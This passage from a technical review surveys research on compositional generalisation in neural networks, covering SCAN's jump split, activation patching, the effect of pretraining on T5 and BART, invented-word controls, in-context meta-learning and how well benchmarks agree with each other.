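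| Odd or even position of the answer | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The full-trace model scored at least 99.7% in every design on new expressions for which the shortcut still worked, so its failures don't come from an inability to learn the task. In the first five designs, the answer is one of ten digits, so a random answer would match the shortcut about 10% of the time, far below the observed rates.

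The last design has only two possible answers, and the test reverses the link between position and answer. Every wrong answer therefore matches the shortcut, so the shortcut rate of 90.3% gives no information beyond the accuracy of 9.7%. In the design with the last three results, at least 19% of the answers were neither correct nor what the shortcut predicted.

Yang and colleagues also discarded designs that would have made the comparison unfair, either because the recursive model could decode the signal from its own context or because that context contained too little information to determine the right answer.

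A planted shortcut is designed to fit every training example. The experiment shows that the full-trace model learns such a rule when one is available, but it does not show that a similar rule caused the model's failure on longer traces.

### Tracing an answer inside the network

Even a high score can come from a shortcut. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports this in recurrent-depth transformers, which run the same layers several times. A network received a starting entity and a chain of relations and had to name the entity at the end. For example, "performer" and then "spouse" lead from the song *Imagine* to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The networks were trained on invented entities and chains of up to 40 steps, and then did well on chains of 80.

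To find out which parts of the chain the answer depended on, Kohli and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces one of a network's internal states and measures the effect on its output:

1. They chose a 60-hop test example, the clean example, and a second 60-hop example at random.
2. They ran the network on both and stored its internal state at every position in the chain and at every layer of every pass.
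3. They ran the clean example again, replacing a single state with the stored state from the same place in the random example.
4. They measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct entity minus the score of its strongest competitor.
5. They repeated this for every position and layer.

A large drop in the margin means the answer depends on the replaced state. The large drops were mostly at the last few relations in the chain, so the network was getting its answer from those relations.

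The suffix of a chain can be enough to determine where the chain leads. Suppose there are four entities, A, B, C and D. Relation *r* leads from A and B to C, and from C and D to D. Relation *s* leads from A and B to A, and from C and D to B. Any chain that ends in *r* and then *s* leads to B, wherever it starts, so a network can memorise that ending and ignore everything before it.

Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the data to prevent this. They made each of ten relations a random permutation of 200 entities, so two different entities never lead to the same one through the same relation. Chains that follow the same relations from different starting points therefore end at different entities, however long the chains are, and the suffix alone no longer determines the answer. On the new data, a network that ran its layers eight times in training learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it handled up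 to 24 with more passes at test time.

The rebuilt data are stronger evidence than the patching, which the researchers illustrate with one example. When the last relations in a chain determine the answer, changing an earlier one doesn't change the correct answer, so even a network that followed all 60 steps could show little effect at the early positions. Patching showed which part of the input mattered, but the researchers needed new data to test whether the network could follow a whole chain.

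Patching can also do the reverse and restore a correct state in a run with corrupted input. Kohli and colleagues used this on a task that closely resembles the jump split. Training included 40,000 single facts, but 5% of them never appeared in a two-hop question, just as "jump" never appears in a longer command. An ordinary eight-layer transformer failed on every two-hop question made from that 5%.

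The researchers corrupted the first half of a question, restored the original state at one layer, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They also applied the network's output layer to its intermediate states (the logit lens) to see which entity each state encoded. For the isolated facts, the ordinary transformer did not identify the intermediate entity until about the seventh layer, after it had passed the layers where the second fact was stored. A recurrent-depth network runs through the same layers again, so it could use the facts stored there for the second step. Comparing outputs could not have shown that the failure came from where the network stores its facts.

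### Rules that nobody listed

A list of candidate rules can leave out the one that a network follows, and a measure that ranks the candidates will still put one of them first. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's task with the modifier "thrice", a convolutional network followed none of the candidate rules when only six of the 40 words appeared with "thrice" in training. Yet its description length was much lower for the rule of writing the symbol once than for the rule of writing it three times.

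Removing a known shortcut can also introduce a new one. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, they left some templates out of the added data. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that imply the hypothesis, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained many passive premises that don't imply the hypothesis, so McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned to reject every pair with a passive premise, which was not one of the three wrong rules they had originally proposed.

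Another approach, which needs no list, is to keep one part of the input fixed, change what surrounds it, and check whether the network treats that part differently when it shouldn't. Yang and colleagues proved a result that supports this test. Suppose a rule that uses the whole trace fits the training data and has a shorter description than any rule that fits the data using only the current subproblem. Then for at least one subproblem from training, the whole-trace rule gives the right answer in the original trace and a different answer when the subproblem stands alone. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that subproblem, and it doesn't cover rules that depend on a subproblem's surroundings but lack the shorter description.

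On SCAN, Loula and colleagues' network translated "walk around right" correctly inside a longer command but not on its own. The other words in the longer command must have affected the translation, but we can't tell from these two answers alone which words did.

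## What the test shows about pretrained language models

The networks in the 2018 experiment started from random weights, so everything they learned about "jump" came from SCAN. A pretrained language model has already trained on a large collection of text, where "jump" occurs in many sentences, often in the same positions as "walk" and "run". When the model is fine-tuned (trained further) on SCAN, the data still contain no composed "jump" command, but the model no longer depends on a single example to learn that "jump" is a verb like the others.

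Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, describe two ways in which pretraining breaks the design. The pretraining text contains the word in contexts that the experimenters meant to withhold, and contains it far more often than they intended. The paper compares this with the 1958 "wug" test, in which Jean Berko asked children for the plural of an invented word. If she had asked about slugs instead, the children could have answered correctly from memory.

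One objection is that web text doesn't pair "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, so the wrong rule still fits all the fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues reply that the test then measures whether a model can adapt to a new task when some familiar words are missing from part of the training data. The original question was whether a learner can use a word in a construction where it has never seen it.

### Scores with and without pretraining

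In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned several pretrained models on the jump split and compared them with the same architectures trained from scratch. Most of the models were versions of T5, an encoder–decoder transformer. The accuracies are averages over at least three runs.

| Pretraining data | Parameters | From scratch | Pretrained |
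|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly English web text (T5) | 220 million | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Mainly English web text (T5) | 3 billion | 0.0% | 96.1% |
| 101 languages, less than 5% English | base size | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| 101 languages, less than 5% English | 3-billion size | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Mainly program code | 220 million | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Protein sequences | 220 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| German–French translation | 74 million | 2.9% | 62.7% |

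Among the base-size T5 models, only the one pretrained mainly on English did well on SCAN's jump split, where it scored 88 points higher than the code model. Orhan's conclusion that code helps about as much as natural language holds for the average over seven SCAN splits, on which the code model scored 66.4% and the English model 65.2%.

The German–French model's 62.7% is harder to explain by exposure to English. Furrer and colleagues had suggested that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for each other, but a model trained on German and French has had little chance to learn which English words are similar. Orhan therefore takes the result as evidence against their explanation. Pretraining on many words may also build general ways of combining them that then apply to a new word, much as in Patel and colleagues' frozen network, but Orhan's experiment doesn't test this.

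Pretraining doesn't guarantee success on the jump split. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) found that T5 scored 95.0% on it, while BART, another pretrained encoder–decoder model, scored only 0.4% despite scoring 99.1% on the random split. Success is hard to interpret when a model has seen the word in pretraining, but that exposure is no reason to discount a failure like BART's.

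### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

To restore the control, Kim and colleagues replaced the held-out words with new ones. They used COGS instead of SCAN and fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter T5. In one version, they replaced each held-out word with a string of letters such as "bahufowu" and checked that none of these strings occurred in T5's pretraining text. T5 splits such a string into shorter pieces that already have embeddings. In the other version, they replaced each word with a single new symbol that had its own embedding and could not have occurred in pretraining.

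The table separates two kinds of difficulty. If "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, the lexical test uses it as an object, while the control test uses it as a subject in a new sentence.

| Form of the held-out words | All COGS gaps | Lexical gaps only | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings, four kinds | 64.2–69.2% | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
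| New embedding, random start | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embedding, average of existing ones | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| Embedding left unused in pretraining | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

Invented strings lowered overall accuracy by 14 to 19 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had overestimated how well T5 generalises. But with these strings, T5 did no worse on the lexical gaps than on the control test. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the words being unfamiliar, and little from their new positions.

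New embeddings gave a different result. When they started from random values, T5 got 79.3% of the control sentences right but only 36.8% of the sentences that put the word in a new position. T5 had perfectly learned the training examples containing the new symbols, and about 97% of its answers on the lexical gaps included at least one of them. So it could produce the symbols for new sentences, but it usually got another part of the answer wrong.

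Kim and colleagues also pretrained a smaller T5 on different amounts of text and then tested it with new embeddings. It scored 74.9% with no pretraining, 51.6% after 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 78.7% after 100 million and 72.2% after a billion. The publicly released version, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored 27.9%. They describe this as a case where more pretraining does harm. The evidence for a steady trend is weak, because accuracy rose again at 100 million tokens and the released version had also trained on different text. The results do show that a pretrained network can be worse than an untrained one at using a word whose embedding it has never processed.

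Sun and colleagues repeated the test on SCAN's turn-left split and on GeoQuery, again replacing words with strings. Accuracy dropped sharply for the pretrained models but did not drop for the models trained from scratch, which had no earlier knowledge of the original words to lose.

T5 and BART are several generations older than the language models of 2026, so these results are not enough to judge current ones. A controlled test is also harder to run now, because it requires access to the pretraining text, to check that a string is absent from it, and to the model's weights, to add an embedding. SCAN has been online since 2018, so a recent model may have trained on its test answers.

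### Learning a word from the prompt

A language model can also learn a new word from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, where training stores the information in the weights. In the jump test, the updates that lower JUMP's score don't happen during in-context learning, because they are changes to the weights.

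In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared how transformers generalize from these two sources using partial exposure, which withholds one combination of two features. They trained small transformers on artificial items with two features, only one of which determined the label. Transformers that had learned the labels in their weights classified the withheld combination entirely by the relevant feature, as a rule-based learner would.

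For the other case, Chan and colleagues first trained the transformers to use examples in the input. They paired items with labels at random in every sequence, so memorizing the pairs didn't help with later sequences. They then put the three visible combinations in the input and asked about the fourth. The transformers now chose the labels of the two examples that resembled it equally often, which is exemplar-based behaviour. But after training on sequences where only the rule gave the right answer, they followed the rule in context too.

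Chan and colleagues also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model prompts with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. The model used the relevant feature more often than in a control condition where colour and shape predicted the label equally well. A model with one billion parameters showed almost no preference for the relevant feature, and one with seven billion fell in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that the rule-like structure of language encourages rule-based generalisation, but that only larger models learn it. They did not test how the large model generalises from information in its weights, because that would have required retraining it on controlled data.

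A difference between the tasks may explain why Chan's networks generalised by rules from what was stored in their weights, while networks fail on the jump split. Chan's task only required a network to ignore one feature, whereas "jump twice" requires it to use both words. In-weights learning also does not always favour rules, since Dasgupta and colleagues' LSTM showed a strong exemplar bias on film reviews.

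### Training on many small grammars

In their 2023 work on meta-learning for compositionality, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters specifically to learn in context. They trained it on a long series of small tasks, called episodes. In each episode, the network received a few study examples and a new instruction, which it had to answer using the examples.

The network trained on 100,000 episodes of the invented-word task that people had been given. Each episode had its own random grammar, with four words for single colours and three function words. The network's weights were then frozen, and it was tested with the 14 study instructions that people had seen, whose grammar was not among those used in training. The best of ten runs answered every test instruction correctly.

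A control experiment shows that the result depended on having the study examples in the input. Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on the same 100,000 episodes but left out the study examples, so it could not tell what a word meant in a given episode. After fine-tuning on the 14 instructions, it was no more accurate than a transformer trained on those instructions alone, which got none of the test instructions right.

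SCAN has only one grammar, so Lake and Baroni created variety by changing the meanings of its words:

1. They drew ten study examples and a new command from the training set of the split.
2. In 95% of episodes, they shuffled the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" among themselves, and separately shuffled the six actions. "Twice", "and" and the other function words kept their meanings.
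3. The network had to infer the episode's meanings from the study examples and translate the new command.
4. In the test, all words had their original meanings, and the study examples for the jump split always included "jump" with the answer JUMP.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Trained on episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
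| COGS, lexical gaps | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The shuffling gives the network some of the examples that the jump split was designed to withhold. If "walk" becomes "jump" in an episode, the training command "walk twice" becomes "jump twice". In one shuffled episode in 36, WALK also becomes JUMP, which produces the held-out translation. The wrong rule therefore no longer fits the training data. But a network that only memorised this translation would fail in most other episodes, where "jump" has another meaning, so the network has to learn to combine the meanings given in the study examples.

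The method failed completely on SCAN's length split and on the three structural gaps in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if the particular command is new. Shuffling words doesn't create longer answers or new sentence patterns, so the network gets no practice with either.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found a similar effect on a different task. After training on many tasks, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

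In 2023, Lake and Baroni also reported preliminary experiments suggesting that GPT-4 still had difficulty with this kind of generalisation, or at least that its ability to do it was an open question. Later models may behave differently.

### Invented nouns and ordinary training

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) asks whether ordinary next-word prediction can teach a general expectation about new words without specially designed episodes. He trained small language models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters from scratch on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The three words before "thing" gave the object's shape, colour and texture. For each of the 32 nouns, all the objects it named had the same shape but varied in colour and texture.

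A learner could infer from this that any new noun will also go with a single shape. Children seem to form such expectations, which psychologists call overhypotheses. Cacioli tested the models by comparing the probabilities they gave two shape words after a noun. Over 120 runs, the models always preferred the right shape for nouns from training. For nouns they had never seen, they chose correctly only 51–52% of the time in the main condition, compared with 50% for guessing.

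This result is evidence against the models only if each test item also shows an object with the new noun. Without such an example, even a perfect learner would have to guess, because knowing that all blickets share a shape doesn't help it work out which shape goes with a different noun. Cacioli also ran a Bayesian model on the same data, and it correctly inferred that shape was constant within each noun. The training data therefore contain the regularity, but a test item may still lack the information needed to apply it.

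Another of his tests gives clearer evidence of a shortcut rule. He trained models on two groups of nouns, one with constant shapes and one with constant textures, each with its own sentence pattern. For the texture nouns, the models chose correctly 98–100% of the time when the test included the sentence pattern, but only 14–24% of the time when it gave only the noun. They had apparently learned to rely on the pattern instead of the noun. Cacioli notes that they may also have fallen back on shape, the more common case. Because the models were tiny and were trained only on artificial sentences, neither result can be extended to large pretrained models.

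### Whether gains on SCAN carry over to other tasks

In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) asked whether a network that does better on the jump split also translates better. They gave transformers two properties similar to those of convolutional networks, which Dessì and Baroni had found do fairly well on this split. The first was a gate, a learned number in each layer that scales the output of self-attention. Self-attention is the mechanism by which each word's representation draws on the others. The second was a preference for nearby words, which they built in three ways. They trained all the networks from scratch.

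They also made a French counterpart of the jump split from the proceedings of the European Parliament. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In training, eight nouns each appeared with only one adjective. "Solution", for example, appeared only with "permanent", which follows the noun in French. The test paired it with adjectives such as "good", which comes before the noun. The score is the share of the 659 test sentences whose translation contained both the expected noun and the expected adjective.

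| Transformer | SCAN jump | German to English (BLEU) | English to Nepali (BLEU) | Noun–adjective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.4% | 34.64 | 4.43 | 64% |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 34.28 | 4.36 | 70% |
| Gate, convolution instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 33.44 | 4.63 | 67% |
| Gate, fixed limit on distance | 33.6% | 34.32 | 4.12 | 68% |
| Gate, learned preference for distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | 5.01 | 73% |

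All four changes raised accuracy on the jump split, but none clearly improved translation from German, which had plenty of training data. Only the last version beat the unmodified transformer in both directions for Nepali and for Sinhala, both of which had little training data. Its largest relative gain was 13.1%, but this was only 0.58 BLEU points because the starting score was very low. It was also the only version with a statistically significant gain on the noun–adjective test. The version with a fixed limit came second on the jump split but last on Nepali, so a higher SCAN score didn't by itself predict better translation. Chaabouni and colleagues recommend that anyone using SCAN to guide network design also check that ordinary translation doesn't get worse.

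The unmodified transformer's mistakes resembled the wrong rule in SCAN. It translated "a good solution" as "une solution adéquate" instead of "une bonne solution". It had replaced the adjective with one that follows the noun, so "solution" still came before the adjective, as it always had in training.

Sun and colleagues examined the wider question of whether different tests of composition rank models in the same order. They ran six kinds of model on 18 splits of four data sets and measured the agreement between each pair of splits with Kendall's τ:

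τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The average agreement between splits was 0.22, which for six models corresponds to ranking about nine of the 15 pairs the same way and six the opposite way. Repeated runs on the same split agreed at 0.76, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. BART, which failed the jump split, got 78.6% on COGS, compared with 56.1% for a transformer trained from scratch.

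Even splits with the same purpose ranked the models differently. Agreement between SCAN's length split and the length splits of the other three data sets ranged from −0.09 to 0.01, no better than chance. Splits of data written by people agreed more with each other, averaging 0.54. The comparison covered only six models, but the results give little reason to expect a model's score on the jump split to predict its rank on other tests.

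Such differences also occur within one data set. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare a COGS task that models generally solve with one on which no model had made progress when they wrote. They argue that the gap reflects deep properties of the two tasks.
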